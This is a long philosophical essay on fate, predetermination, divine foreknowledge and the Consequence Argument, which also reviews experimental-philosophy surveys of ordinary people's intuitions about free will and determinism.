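The first condition excludes the trivial sense in which everything is determined once it has happened. Aristotle called the past and present necessary in that sense, and Anscombe sets it aside because "what interests us is pre-determination". Carr notes that what comes "before" the result need not come earlier in time. When a chess position allows only one legal move, the position and the rules determine that move, and they come before it logically rather than in time.

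Anscombe thinks people assume predetermination much more often than they have grounds for. When a steel ball drops onto a pin and must fall to the left or the right, many people will insist that something settled which way it would go. Anscombe replies that unless they believe a physical theory from which this follows, they should allow that the ball may have been undetermined until it moved. This doesn't show that the ball *was* undetermined, and a convinced Newtonian does have such a theory. But Anscombe thinks Newton's admirers have drawn the wrong lesson from the solar system. She compares the planets to a children's card game in which players turn over the cards they were dealt and the most reds wins, so the deal settles every later position. She thinks animals are more like chess pieces, because they never break the laws of motion but those laws seldom determine where they go.

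Newton's laws of motion and gravity leave out electrical, chemical and muscular forces, so one could object that the laws of *all* the forces would dictate everything. Anscombe grants that someone may believe this, but says that believing Newton's mechanics doesn't commit anyone to it. A physicist may even require a well-isolated experiment to have only one possible result without holding any view about the universe as a whole. Predetermination can therefore be local, with some outcomes settled in advance and others not.

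She also describes a weaker connection, in which a *necessitating* cause cannot fail to have its effect unless something prevents it. Rabies is a necessitating cause of death, because nobody who has it survives without treatment. But catching rabies does not predetermine that a person will die, since treatment may still be possible.

### Being true in advance

The oldest argument for fatalism relies only on claims about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that it begins from the *principle of bivalence*, that every statement is either true or false. This seems to include statements about the future. Aristotle discussed the argument in chapter 9 of *On Interpretation*, using a sea battle as his example. In the version in the encyclopedia's entry on fatalism, one person says in 1900 that there will be a sea battle on 1 January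 2100 and another says there won't. One of them is right. The fatalist infers that the battle has to happen if the first is right and can't happen if the second is, so it is pointless for the admirals to deliberate about whether to fight.

In its simplest form the argument rests on a mistake about where "necessarily" belongs. Let p be the statement that the battle will happen. Logic guarantees:

□(p → p)

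That is, necessarily, if the battle will happen, then it will happen. But the fatalist needs:

p → □p

Necessarily, if the battle will happen, it will happen. The same is true of any statement, but it doesn't follow that if the battle will happen, it will happen necessarily. Necessarily, if Ruth is wearing a scarf, she is wearing one, but she could still have left it at home. A similar mistake is to infer "either the battle will necessarily happen or it necessarily won't" from "necessarily, the battle will happen or it won't".

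Vihvelin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports almost universal agreement that people can have free will even if there are truths about everything they will do. What is true today about Ruth's actions tomorrow depends on what she does tomorrow. If she will keep quiet, it is true today that she will, but if she were going to speak, it would be true today that she will speak.

On the traditional reading, Aristotle avoided fatalism by denying that the statement about the battle is true or false yet. That is a drastic step, and an unnecessary one if the fatalist has only misplaced a "necessarily". But some fatalists don't make that mistake. They argue that if the prediction was true in 1900, its having been true is a fact about the past, which nobody can change. Diodorus Cronus, who died around 284 BCE, used the necessity of past truths in his "Master Argument", which concluded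 that nothing is possible except what is or will be true. The best reply to the argument from past truth is that "it was true in 1900 that there would be a battle in 2100" is only grammatically about 1900, because its truth depends on what happens in 2100.

In 1962 the American philosopher Richard Taylor published a version that relies on conditions. A naval commander is about to issue an order. Suppose that, as things stand, order A is sufficient for a battle tomorrow and order B is sufficient for there being no battle. Taylor argued:

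1. If A is sufficient for a battle, then a battle is a necessary condition of his issuing A. Likewise, the absence of a battle is a necessary condition of his issuing B.
2. Nobody can perform an act if a condition necessary for it is missing, whether the condition belongs to the past, the present or the future.
3. Either there will be a battle tomorrow or there won't.
4. If there will be one, a necessary condition of B is missing, so he can't issue B. If there won't be one, he can't issue A.
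5. So it is not up to him which order he issues.

Step 2 is the weak one, though it sounds plausible because people think of conditions such as having a working radio. Suppose Ruth's speaking up at the meeting would have been sufficient for a row. A row was then a necessary condition of her speaking, and since there was no row, Taylor's principle implies that she couldn't have spoken. But there was no row only because she kept quiet, so its absence is no evidence that she couldn't have spoken. Taylor defended the principle by arguing that we all accept it for the past. Someone opening a newspaper to find out whether there was a battle yesterday doesn't think the matter is up to him, and Taylor saw no reason to treat tomorrow differently. Most people would say that causation is the reason, since the commander's order can bring about tomorrow's battle, but nothing the newspaper reader does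 can bring about yesterday's.

The novelist David Foster Wallace wrote his undergraduate philosophy thesis on Taylor's argument. In one of his examples, a nuclear bomb would have left radiation behind if it had exploded. If there is no radiation today, the bomb can't have gone off yesterday, but it doesn't follow that nobody was able to set it off then.

### Being known in advance

Ordinary foreknowledge doesn't constrain anyone, because the belief could have turned out false. This is true, for example, of a lecturer who knows in September that term begins on 3 October. The problem for free will arises with an *infallible* believer, one who cannot believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) sets out the argument in ten steps, summarised below. Let T be the statement that Ruth will keep quiet tomorrow, and call a fact *now-necessary*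 if nobody can do anything about it any more.

1. Yesterday God infallibly believed T.
2. Whatever happened in the past is now-necessary. So it is now-necessary that God believed T.
3. Necessarily, if God believed T, then T is true.
4. If one thing is now-necessary, and it necessarily brings a second thing with it, then the second is now-necessary too. So T is now-necessary.
5. If T is now-necessary, Ruth cannot do anything but keep quiet.
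6. Someone who cannot do otherwise does not act freely. So Ruth will not keep quiet freely.

Let B stand for God's past belief that T is true, and N for "it is now-necessary that". This argument derives N(T) from N(B) and □(B → T). The simple fatalist misplaced a "necessarily" because he had only the necessary conditional, but this argument also has N(B), which follows from the necessity of the past. Philosophers generally agree that the argument is valid, so anyone who wants both an infallible God and human freedom must reject a premise.

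The fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham rejected step 2. The fact that Ruth got up two hours before keeping quiet at a meeting seems to be about early this morning, but until the meeting is over she can still prevent it from being a fact by speaking. Philosophers call such facts *soft*, and Ockhamists say that God's past beliefs about the future are soft too. If Ruth were going to speak, God would have believed something else yesterday. But a belief someone held yesterday seems to be a real state of that person's mind that is already past, whereas "two hours before keeping quiet" is only a way of describing Ruth's getting up. Ockham's reply also doesn't help against determinism, because the arrangement of matter before Ruth was born is not about her at all.

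Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, tried to explain how God could know free acts in advance. He proposed that God has *middle knowledge*, which is knowledge of what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. Molina placed it between God's knowledge of what is possible and his knowledge of what will happen. God knows, for example, that if Ruth were at this meeting with these colleagues, she would freely keep quiet. By deciding which situations to create, he comes to know everything that will happen, and no earlier cause has determined Ruth's choice.

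Critics ask what could make such a conditional true. If nothing about Ruth or her situation determines what she would do, and the meeting may never take place, there seems to be nothing for God to know. Middle knowledge also doesn't refute the argument above, because explaining how God came to believe T doesn't identify which premise is false. Molina may have denied step 4, but hardly anyone has followed him, because that step closely resembles an axiom of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility.

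*Open theists* deny step 1. They think God has no infallible beliefs about what free people will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Theism* traces the movement's prominence to *The Openness of God*, which Clark Pinnock and four colleagues published in 1994, though A. N. Prior, Peter Geach, Richard Swinburne and others had defended the idea earlier. There are two main ways to defend it:

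- There are no truths yet about what Ruth will freely do, so there is nothing for God to believe. Prior held this, and Patrick Todd has recently defended it at book length.
- There are such truths, but nobody could know them in advance. Swinburne, William Hasker and van Inwagen take this line.

Denying that T is already true does not block the argument by itself. The Stanford entry on foreknowledge points out that one can redefine an infallible being as one who cannot believe T unless T is true or *will become* true, and the argument then works as before. The open theist also has to say that God forms no belief about T either way. That blocks the argument, but it means God has to wait to find out whether T comes true.

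A much older reply, from the sixth-century philosopher Boethius, also rejects step 1, but on the grounds that God is outside time and so didn't believe anything *yesterday*. God sees all of history at once, which Thomas Aquinas compared to the way the center of a circle relates to every point on its circumference. Kant later made the same move when he exempted God from predeterminism. Finally, one can reject step 6 and hold that Ruth may act freely without being able to do otherwise. This was arguably Augustine's view, and Frankfurt's thought experiment has made it popular again.

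The argument can interest people who don't believe in God because it shows how much depends on the past being fixed. Ruth might keep quiet for her own reasons, without God's belief helping to cause her silence, and yet if the premises are true, she is unable to speak.

### Decreed in advance

A decree is different, because whoever issues it decides what will happen. In Christian theology, *predestination* usually means God's decision about who will be saved. That decision alone determines very little about anyone's daily life. A stronger doctrine appears in the Westminster Confession, which English and Scottish Calvinists drew up in 1646. It teaches that God ordained whatever comes to pass, but did so without doing violence to anyone's will.

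In the late sixteenth century, two Catholic orders quarrelled bitterly over how both could be true. The Dominican Domingo Báñez held that no created thing can act unless God first moves it to act. When Ruth decides to keep quiet, God moves her will to that particular decision, and his motion cannot fail. Báñez's followers called this *physical predetermination*. "Physical" here means that God acts on the will as a cause, rather than merely making an option look attractive, and has nothing to do with physics. "Pre-" means that God's motion comes first in the order of causes, not earlier in time, much as the movement of a hand comes before the movement of the pen it holds.

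Molina objected that this destroys freedom. He thought a free agent is one who can act or not act when everything required for acting is in place. If God's motion is among the things required, and the act inevitably follows from it, the agent has no such power. In Molina's view, God acts *with* the will rather than *on* it, and relies on middle knowledge to know what the agent will do.

The Dominicans answered with a distinction about scope. Someone who is sitting has the power to stand, although she can't sit and stand at once. Likewise, they said, someone whose will God is moving to keep quiet still has the power to speak, although she can't be moved that way and speak at once. This distinction is formally correct, and it also defeats the simple fatalist's argument. But it gives Ruth only a power she is certain not to use while God is moving her the other way, and Molina wanted more than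 that. Popes had the dispute examined for about ten years. In 1607 Paul V closed the inquiry without a verdict and forbade each side to condemn the other.

The dispute closely resembles the one between compatibilists and libertarians, but it is not about determinism. For Báñez, God's motion guarantees Ruth's silence, and that motion is not part of any earlier state of the world or of the laws of nature. On his view, God's motion could therefore settle everything she does even if the laws were probabilistic.

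### Designed in advance

A maker could also settle an outcome by choosing starting conditions in order to produce it and then not intervening. The pseudo-random generator described earlier, which multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16, gives a small example. Suppose a programmer wants the third number to be 8. She works backwards and finds that 8 has to follow 1, 1 has to follow 6, and 6 has to follow a seed of 7. She enters 7, and the program prints 6, 1, 8.

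Suppose instead that the program took its seed from the clock, which happened to supply a 7. The rule, the seed and the output are the same, and the 8 is just as determined, but it has a purpose behind it only in the first case. Nobody could find this difference by studying the program as it runs, because it lies in why the program started with that seed.

People who fear determinism often seem to be imagining the programmer. Calling Ruth's silence "predetermined" makes it sound as though somebody chose the early universe so that she would stay silent at her staff meeting. Determinism alone gives no reason to think there was such a plan, and whether one would excuse her is a separate question.

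### The Idle Argument

Everything so far has concerned whether people are able to act otherwise. Another ancient argument is about whether there is any point in acting. According to *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995), Cicero reports in *On Fate* that the Greeks called it the "idle argument", because anyone who accepted it might spend a lifetime doing nothing. Cicero's example is a sick person wondering whether to call a doctor:

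1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BCE, believed that everything happens by fate, which he understood as an unbroken chain of causes. He still thought the argument was bad because, he said, some outcomes are fated together with the actions that lead to them. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it would be absurd to conclude that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, if you are fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, the call is as much a part of fate as the recovery.

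The first premise goes wrong because "whether or not" has two meanings. If you are going to recover, then it is trivially true that you will recover and either will or won't call a doctor. To show that calling is pointless, the argument needs the stronger claim that you *would* recover even if you didn't call, which someone could reasonably believe about a broken fingernail but not about rabies. The philosopher Michael Dummett made a similar point in 1964 about people in wartime London who reasoned that they would either be killed in an air raid or not, so taking shelter was either useless or unnecessary.

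Chrysippus's reply also works for determinism, but it leaves open whether a patient who doesn't call the doctor was able to. It shows only that calling can make a difference. For that reason, the Blog of the APA objects that fatalists like Taylor never made the claim their critics attack, that human action has no influence on the future. Taylor could agree that the commander's order brings about the battle, but he denied that the commander had a choice about which order to give.

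### Which claims entail which

The claims in this table are about all future human acts, except for the last two, which may concern a single outcome.

| Claim | Does it entail determinism? | Does determinism entail it? | Does it require a mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are already truths about what everyone will do | No | Yes | No |
| An infallible being already knows what everyone will do | No | No | Yes, one that knows |
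| God has decreed what everyone will do | No | No | Yes, one that decides |
| A maker chose the starting conditions to guarantee an outcome | No | No | Yes, one that plans |
| An outcome will come whatever anyone does | No | No | No |

The "yes" in the first row comes from Vihvelin's entry. If the past and the laws entail everything people will do, there are truths about what they will do, but such truths could also exist in a world of chance. The "no" for foreknowledge is less secure, because it assumes that an infallible being could know the result of a chance event without calculating it from the present. The Stanford entry on foreknowledge mentions the suggestion that God sees the future through a kind of "time telescope", which would probably require causes that work backwards in time. If calculation were the only way to know the future, infallible knowledge of everything people will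 do would require their acts to be determined.

The four-state world under Rule 1 is deterministic without a planner. Suppose it starts in A for no reason, and nobody exists inside or outside it. It will still be in D at the fourth tick, although nobody chose, knows or wants that.

An outcome can be guaranteed without determinism. In a variant of Anscombe's ball-and-pins example, the ball goes left or right at each pin by genuine chance, but somebody has fitted a funnel below the pins that leads to a single tray. Nothing settles the ball's path in advance, yet the funnel ensures that every path ends in the tray.

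## What people without philosophical training understand by the terms

Compatibilists and incompatibilists both claim to defend the ordinary idea of free will. The libertarian Robert Kane wrote that most people start as "natural incompatibilists" and that philosophers have to talk them out of it. The compatibilist William Lycan called compatibilism the default position. In *Surveying Freedom* (2005), Nahmias, Morris and colleagues collected claims like these and pointed out that the two sides could not both be right and that nobody had systematically checked.

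What ordinary people think about determinism affects which side has to prove what. If they already see it as a threat to free will, compatibilists can seem to be changing the subject. If they don't, libertarians have to explain why freedom requires something that most people never asked for. Philosophers of free will want a theory that bears on ordinary beliefs about moral responsibility, as Nahmias, Morris and colleagues note in a companion paper, whereas logicians can ignore what the public thinks "validity" means.

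### Jeremy and the supercomputer

Nahmias and colleagues could not simply ask people about "determinism", because in early surveys many people took the word to mean the absence of free will. They described a deterministic world instead. In their story, a supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall's birth, it deduces that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 pm on January 26, 2195, and he does. In other versions he saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging. The participants were undergraduates who had not studied the free will problem, and each answered only one of the questions in this table:

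| What Jeremy does | He does it of his own free will | He deserves blame or praise | He could have chosen not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 16 of 21 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 21 |
| Saves a child | 15 of 22 | 16 of 18 | 8 of 21 |
| Goes jogging | 15 of 19 | Not asked | 6 of 14 |

In the first group, 76 percent said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. With only 21 people, the true share among similar students could plausibly be from about 55 to 90 percent. Combining the three groups in that column gives a firmer figure, 46 of 62. The last column is odder, because most people thought Jeremy saved the child freely, but most of those who answered the other question thought he could not have chosen otherwise. Some of them may agree with Frankfurt that a person can be responsible without having alternatives, though the groups are too small to support much of a conclusion.

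One could object that the story is about prediction, not determinism. Nahmias and colleagues therefore wrote a second story about identical twins, Fred and Barney, in a world where genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred and the kindly Kindersons adopt Barney. Each later finds a wallet containing $1,000. Fred keeps his and Barney returns his, but each would have done the opposite if the other family had raised him. Of 34 participants, 26 said that both men acted of their own free will. In another group, 60 percent blamed Fred and 64 percent praised Barney. This story does not fully describe determinism either, because it never says that a person's beliefs and values *guarantee* what he does, and a cause need not guarantee its effect.

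Nahmias and colleagues, two of them compatibilists and two incompatibilists, concluded only that most people's answers don't support incompatibilism. They did not claim that ordinary people are compatibilists.

### Abstract questions and murder

Two years later, Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got both answers from similar students by changing the question. They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have french fries. Universe B is the same except that earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. Over 90 percent said that our universe is more like B. Each student then answered one of these questions:

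- Can a person in Universe A be fully morally responsible for their actions? 86 percent said no.
- Bill, in Universe A, burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Is he fully morally responsible? 72 percent said yes.

Nichols and Knobe shortened Bill's story to one sentence, in case its length had made people forget which universe he was in. Even then, 50 percent still gave the compatibilist answer.

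Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion explained the difference, so they compared two concrete cases. Most students said a man who cheats on his taxes in Universe A can't be fully responsible, but a clear majority said a rapist there can be. In Universe B, most said both men could be. Nichols and Knobe tentatively concluded that people hold an incompatibilist theory of responsibility and that strong feelings stop them from applying it.

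Kimbrough objects in *Explaining Compatibilist Intuitions About Moral Responsibility* that a judgment isn't an error just because emotion plays a role in it. Nichols and Knobe themselves mention evidence that supports the objection, since some people with impaired emotional responses make bizarre moral judgments. Their account also has trouble explaining why 15 of 19 people called Jeremy's jogging free, since it would hardly upset anyone. Nichols and Knobe give less weight to answers about "free will" because the phrase has become a philosophers' term. But Figdor and a co-author found that ordinary judgments of free will and of responsibility can vary independently, so asking only about responsibility may not reveal what people think about free will.

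Nichols and Knobe also told 19 people about the conflicting results and asked which judgment they would keep. Ten kept the incompatibilist judgment and nine kept the compatibilist one.

### Bypassing

Incompatibilist answers might come from a misunderstanding of determinism. Nahmias suggested in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* that people are afraid of mechanical descriptions of the mind rather than of determinism. Murray and Nahmias (2012) later developed this in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* into the *bypassing* hypothesis, that many people take determinism to mean that their beliefs, desires and decisions have no effect on what they do. On that reading, Ruth would have kept quiet at the meeting even if she had decided to speak, which is close to the thought behind the Idle Argument. Compatibilists agree that nobody would be free in such a world, but determinism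 doesn't imply that decisions have no effect.

There is good evidence that people read the stories this way. Those who think free will is impossible in a deterministic universe also tend to say that what a person believes or wants has no effect there. The description of Universe A may encourage this reading. Each decision there "has to happen the way that it does", and a reader can easily miss the words "given the past" just before that phrase.

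But the correlation does not show which belief comes first. People might start by thinking that determinism destroys agency and infer that beliefs and desires would do nothing. They may also mean something more sophisticated by "no effect". Gunnar Björnsson and Derk Pereboom suggest that some participants accept that causes pass *through* a person's mind but deny that her mental states ultimately make the difference. That would be a real incompatibilist thought about whether she is the source of her actions. According to Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, Björnsson and Pereboom found that most apparent bypassers agree with this reading.

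In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) argues that researchers should stop treating people's strange answers about determinism as mistakes that better study design would remove. People say that a computer's output in a deterministic universe would depend on its data and code, but that a person's actions would not depend on her beliefs and values. They also think that a person in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one. Knobe concludes that people hold an extreme incompatibilist view, on which determinism would rule out ordinary human agency as well as responsibility.

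The computer result counts against the idea that people fail to follow the story, and Knobe seems right that researchers should report such beliefs rather than edit them out. But the beliefs are still poor evidence for incompatibilism. Someone who thinks Ruth's reasons would have no effect under determinism has added something to the definition of determinism, and may judge Ruth unfree only because of that addition.

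### Intrusion

Compatibilist answers raise the opposite worry. A participant may read that the past and the laws of nature settle what Jeremy will do and still imagine that he might not do it. If she then calls him free, she has not judged a deterministic world. Researchers call this *intrusion* because the participant brings a belief in chance or open choice into the story. According to Carstensen, Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues showed in 2020 that intrusion could explain compatibilist results like those in the Jeremy study.

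People seem to believe already that prior events don't determine human choices the way they determine physical events. In an earlier experiment that Nichols and Knobe describe, children and adults considered a pot of water coming to a boil and a girl stealing a candy bar. They were more likely to say that the water *had* to boil, given that everything beforehand was the same, than that the girl had to steal.

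Some people make both mistakes at once. In a reply to Knobe, Sam Murray describes a study he ran with Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis. A fair number of participants agreed both that a person in a deterministic story would act as he did no matter what, and that there was at least a slight chance he could have chosen otherwise even if everything before his decision had been exactly the same. Murray concludes that people without philosophical training have no concept of determinism, so there is no popular view of whether it conflicts with free will. Knobe thinks they have two conflicting intuitions, as many philosophers do. Murray concedes that inconsistent answers alone can't decide between these explanations. But his view fits the remark in Vihvelin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that determinism isn't part of common sense.

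Carstensen tried to find out what people think once the misreadings are gone. His first experiment had 158 online participants, none with a philosophy degree. Each read about a deterministic world and one other, in which events were either "not completely caused" by earlier ones or a matter of probabilities. In each story, somebody decides to have french fries or to get married. Participants rated whether free will is possible in that world, then answered comprehension questions. The table gives the share who said free will is possible, with the number of answers in brackets.

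| World | All answers | Answers with no detected misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 32% (158) | 42% (50) |
| Not completely caused | 89% (66) | 89% (46) |
| Probabilistic | 62% (92) | 91% (43) |

About half of the participants made the bypassing error, even though the deterministic story explicitly said that beliefs, desires and intentions cause people's decisions. Excluding those who misread the story raised the share who saw free will in the deterministic world from 32 to 42 percent. Misunderstanding may therefore explain some incompatibilist answers, but most of the remaining participants still did not see free will in that world. Only 31 people understood both of their stories. Of these, 20 answered as incompatibilists, accepting free will in the other world but not the deterministic one, and 7 accepted it in both. Only 2 denied it in both, so chance itself did not seem to stop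 people from seeing free will.

These are the best figures on people who understand the stories, but they come from a small and unusual group. Carstensen had to discard about two thirds of the answers about the deterministic world, and people who pass comprehension tests may think differently from people who fail them.

### Culture and beliefs about the mind

Most participants in the early studies were American students. In *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011), Nichols reported that people in diverse cultures reject determinism but disagree about whether it would undermine responsibility. In *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (2019), Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. Participants tended to hold a wrongdoer responsible even if he lacked alternatives or was not the ultimate source of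 his act. Being the source mattered more to American, European and Middle Eastern participants than to Asian ones. Across cultures, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see free will as incompatible with determinism. This fits rather poorly with Kane's view that people start out as incompatibilists.

Views about the mind also seem to matter. Dualists think the mind is a non-physical thing, and physicalists think everything is physical. In *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, Wisniewski, Deutschländer and Haynes (2019) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and Singapore and found that belief in dualism predicted belief in free will better than beliefs about determinism did. This might mean that dualists and physicalists have different concepts of free will, with physicalists more inclined to incompatibilism.

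Carstensen's second experiment tested that idea on 132 people, including scientists he recruited to include more physicalists. At first, physicalists were less likely than dualists to see free will in a deterministic world. But they were more likely to commit the bypassing error, and once Carstensen excluded the answers with misreadings, he found no significant difference. In 34 percent of the 58 remaining answers, respondents saw free will in the deterministic world. Carstensen, Stephan Sellmaier, Paul Taylor and Ophelia Deroy defended the same conclusion in a 2025 article, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*.

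The thesis data don't fully support the title. Fifty-eight answers are too few to establish that the groups agree, since a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The test for intrusion is a bigger problem. Carstensen asked whether the man in the story could have made a different decision if time went back to just before he made it, and counted "yes" as a misreading of the deterministic world. But many compatibilists would answer "yes", meaning that he would have decided differently if he had wanted to. The test may therefore have excluded the people whose views were in dispute. In the first experiment, participants could choose an answer that spelled out this meaning. The bypassing test may wrongly exclude incompatibilists instead, namely the kind that Björnsson and Pereboom describe.

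### What a survey can settle

*Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and found the results on determinism inconclusive. This evidence justifies neither of the confident claims that began this research: that nearly everybody starts out as an incompatibilist, or that compatibilism is what people mean by "free will".

Philosophers can also use surveys to check whether they are analyzing the ordinary idea or replacing it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) cites the article by Carstensen and colleagues for the claim that people ordinarily picture a free choice as a fork in the road. This supports his view that free will requires alternatives. But he also argues that the fork can exist under determinism, which needs a separate argument, especially since the same article reports that most people would disagree.

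Surveys can show what people mean by "free will", but they can't settle whether it is compatible with determinism, just as asking people what they mean by "prime number" wouldn't establish whether there is a largest one. The analogy may be imperfect, because the content of free will depends more on how people use the idea. Even so, people can misapply their own concepts, as they often do with probability, and few have worked out the consequences of free will and determinism that decide whether the two are compatible.

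Explaining those consequences to participants first would not help much. Nahmias and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about what the consequences are, so explaining them amounts to giving the arguments for one side. The participants would then no longer be untrained, and their answers would depend on the quality of the arguments they had heard.

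## The Consequence Argument: whether determinism removes the ability to do otherwise

Incompatibilists, who hold that determinism rules out free will, rely most on the *Consequence Argument*, which Carl Ginet put forward in 1966 and van Inwagen later developed. The argument is that if determinism is true, everything people do follows from the laws of nature together with the state of the world before anybody was born. Nobody has any choice about the laws or that past state. So nobody has any choice about what follows from them, including every human action.

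In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), van Inwagen applies this reasoning to a judge in a country where raising his right hand at a certain moment would spare a condemned criminal. The judge thinks it over calmly and keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies. Nobody has drugged, hypnotized or pressured the judge, and his arm works normally, so he could have raised his hand if anyone is ever able to do otherwise.

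### The derivation

In his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*, van Inwagen gave a version that uses a special symbol. Let Np mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Vihvelin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out his two rules for it:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

According to Alpha, nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, such as that 2 + 2 = 4. Van Inwagen illustrated Beta with the example of an exploding sun. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

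Let H be a complete description of the world at some time before people existed, L all the laws of nature, and P the statement that the judge keeps his hand down.

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((H & L) → P) | Determinism |
| 2 | □(H → (L → P)) | From 1, by logic |
| 3 | N(H → (L → P)) | From 2, by Alpha |
| 4 | NH | Premise: the past is fixed |
| 5 | N(L → P) | From 3 and 4, by Beta |
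| 6 | NL | Premise: the laws are fixed |
| 7 | NP | From 5 and 6, by Beta |

So if determinism is true, nobody, including the judge, ever had a choice about whether he kept his hand down. P can stand for any truth about what anybody does, so the same conclusion follows for every action.

The derivation's conclusion is only that nobody had a choice about the judge's inaction, not that his hand *necessarily* stayed down, so it avoids the simple fatalist's mistake. The argument from God's foreknowledge works the same way, with God's past belief in place of the early universe and the laws.

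Some compatibilists thought that no argument like the Consequence Argument could succeed, because the everyday tests for whether someone could have done otherwise don't involve determinism. In reply, van Inwagen invents a doctrine that God foresees every act and that no foreseen act is free. The everyday tests don't involve this doctrine either, but it obviously conflicts with free will. So anyone who rejects the Consequence Argument has to find the step that fails.

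### Does Beta hold?

An early objection to Beta relied on the theory that being able to do something just means that you would do it if you tried. On this theory, steps 4 and 6 are true, because nobody who tried to change the past or the laws would succeed. But step 7 is false, because the judge would have raised his hand if he had tried. Incompatibilists answered that Beta was more plausible than any such theory of ability, and even compatibilists had given up the simplest ones.

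In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample that doesn't depend on any theory of ability. They first showed that Alpha and Beta together imply a further rule, *agglomeration*: from Np and Nq, infer N(p & q). The proof is short:

1. It is a truth of logic that p → (q → (p & q)), so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it.
2. Given Np, Beta yields N(q → (p & q)).
3. Given Nq, Beta yields N(p & q).

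Suppose Ruth has a fair coin in her pocket that she could toss but doesn't. The coin does not land heads, and she has no choice about that, because she can't make a fair coin land heads. Likewise, she has no choice about its not landing tails. But she does have a choice about whether it lands neither heads nor tails, since she could toss it. Agglomeration therefore fails. Hardly anyone doubts Alpha, so Beta must be invalid, as van Inwagen conceded in 2000.

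He repaired the argument by changing the definition of N. On the new definition, a truth is *untouchable* if nobody is, or ever has been, able to do anything such that, if they did it, the truth *might* have been false. Ruth is able to toss the coin, and if she did, it might land heads. So the truth that the coin does not land heads is not untouchable, and the counterexample no longer works.

Van Inwagen had been wrong about the old Beta, so he had limited confidence in the new one. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, gives a proof of the new Beta. A proposition is untouchable if and only if it is true and would still be true if anyone did any of the things they are able to do. Suppose that both p and "if p then q" are untouchable, and take any act that someone is able to perform. If they performed it, both would still be true, so q would be true as well. Therefore q is untouchable.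 The proof needs only a few standard principles about what would happen if things were different, and Hausmann concludes that the two sides can now concentrate on the argument's premises.

This rescue makes the argument's premises harder to defend. "Nobody has a choice about the past" sounds obvious, but "untouchable" is a technical term, so the claim that the past and the laws are untouchable needs its own support.

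Other incompatibilists keep the original N and replace Beta with a weaker rule, *Closure*: from Np and □(p → q), infer Nq. The argument then has three lines: nobody has a choice about H & L; necessarily, if H & L then P; so nobody has a choice about P. In *Free Will and Intensional Operators*, Lampert and Waldrop (2026) show that, given modest assumptions, Closure is valid if and only if N applies to both or neither of any two necessarily equivalent statements. They also describe possible counterexamples.

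In one of these, Nina raises her hand and has a choice about doing so. In the statement "Nina actually raises her hand", the word "actually" refers to our world. What happens in our world is the same from the standpoint of every possible world, so the statement, if true, is necessarily true. Yet since Nina has a choice about whether she raises her hand, it seems odd to say she has no choice about whether she actually raises it. Closure would require us to say so, because a necessary truth follows from anything, including truths that nobody has a choice about.

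The example doesn't undermine van Inwagen's repaired version. If Nina had kept her hand down, it would still have been true *of our world* that she raises her hand in it. That truth is therefore untouchable in the technical sense, even if Nina has a choice about it in some other sense.

### Slote's objection: facts that run through the agent

In 1982 Michael Slote argued that Beta might fail even without coins, because some kinds of necessity are *selective*: they arise only in particular ways and don't extend to everything that follows from them. Fischer's *Power Necessity* (1986) discusses two of Slote's examples. In the first, someone promises Jones that he will go to a party, and promises Smith that he will bring champagne if he goes. He is obliged to go, and obliged to bring champagne if he goes, but he isn't obliged simply to bring champagne, because he promised nobody that. In the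 second, Jules is at the bank because his boss sent him, so his being there is no accident. He has to be alive to be there, but he is alive only because an accidental swerve saved him from a truck.

Slote thought that unavoidability was selective too. Past events and the laws are unavoidable for the judge now because their explanations don't involve his present desires and beliefs. But the explanation of his keeping his hand down does involve them, so the unavoidability of the past and the laws doesn't imply that keeping his hand down was unavoidable.

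Fischer objects that an event can have more than one explanation. Under determinism, one explanation of the judge's inaction includes his deliberation, but another consists only of the state of the world before his birth and the laws. If an event is unavoidable whenever *some* explanation leaves out the agent's motives, the judge's inaction is unavoidable after all. Slote could reply that an event is unavoidable only if *no* explanation includes them. Fischer gives a counterexample to this version. A sailor decides to sail west, not knowing that the wind and the state of his boat would prevent him from going in any other direction. His going west is unavoidable even though he does it because he wants to.

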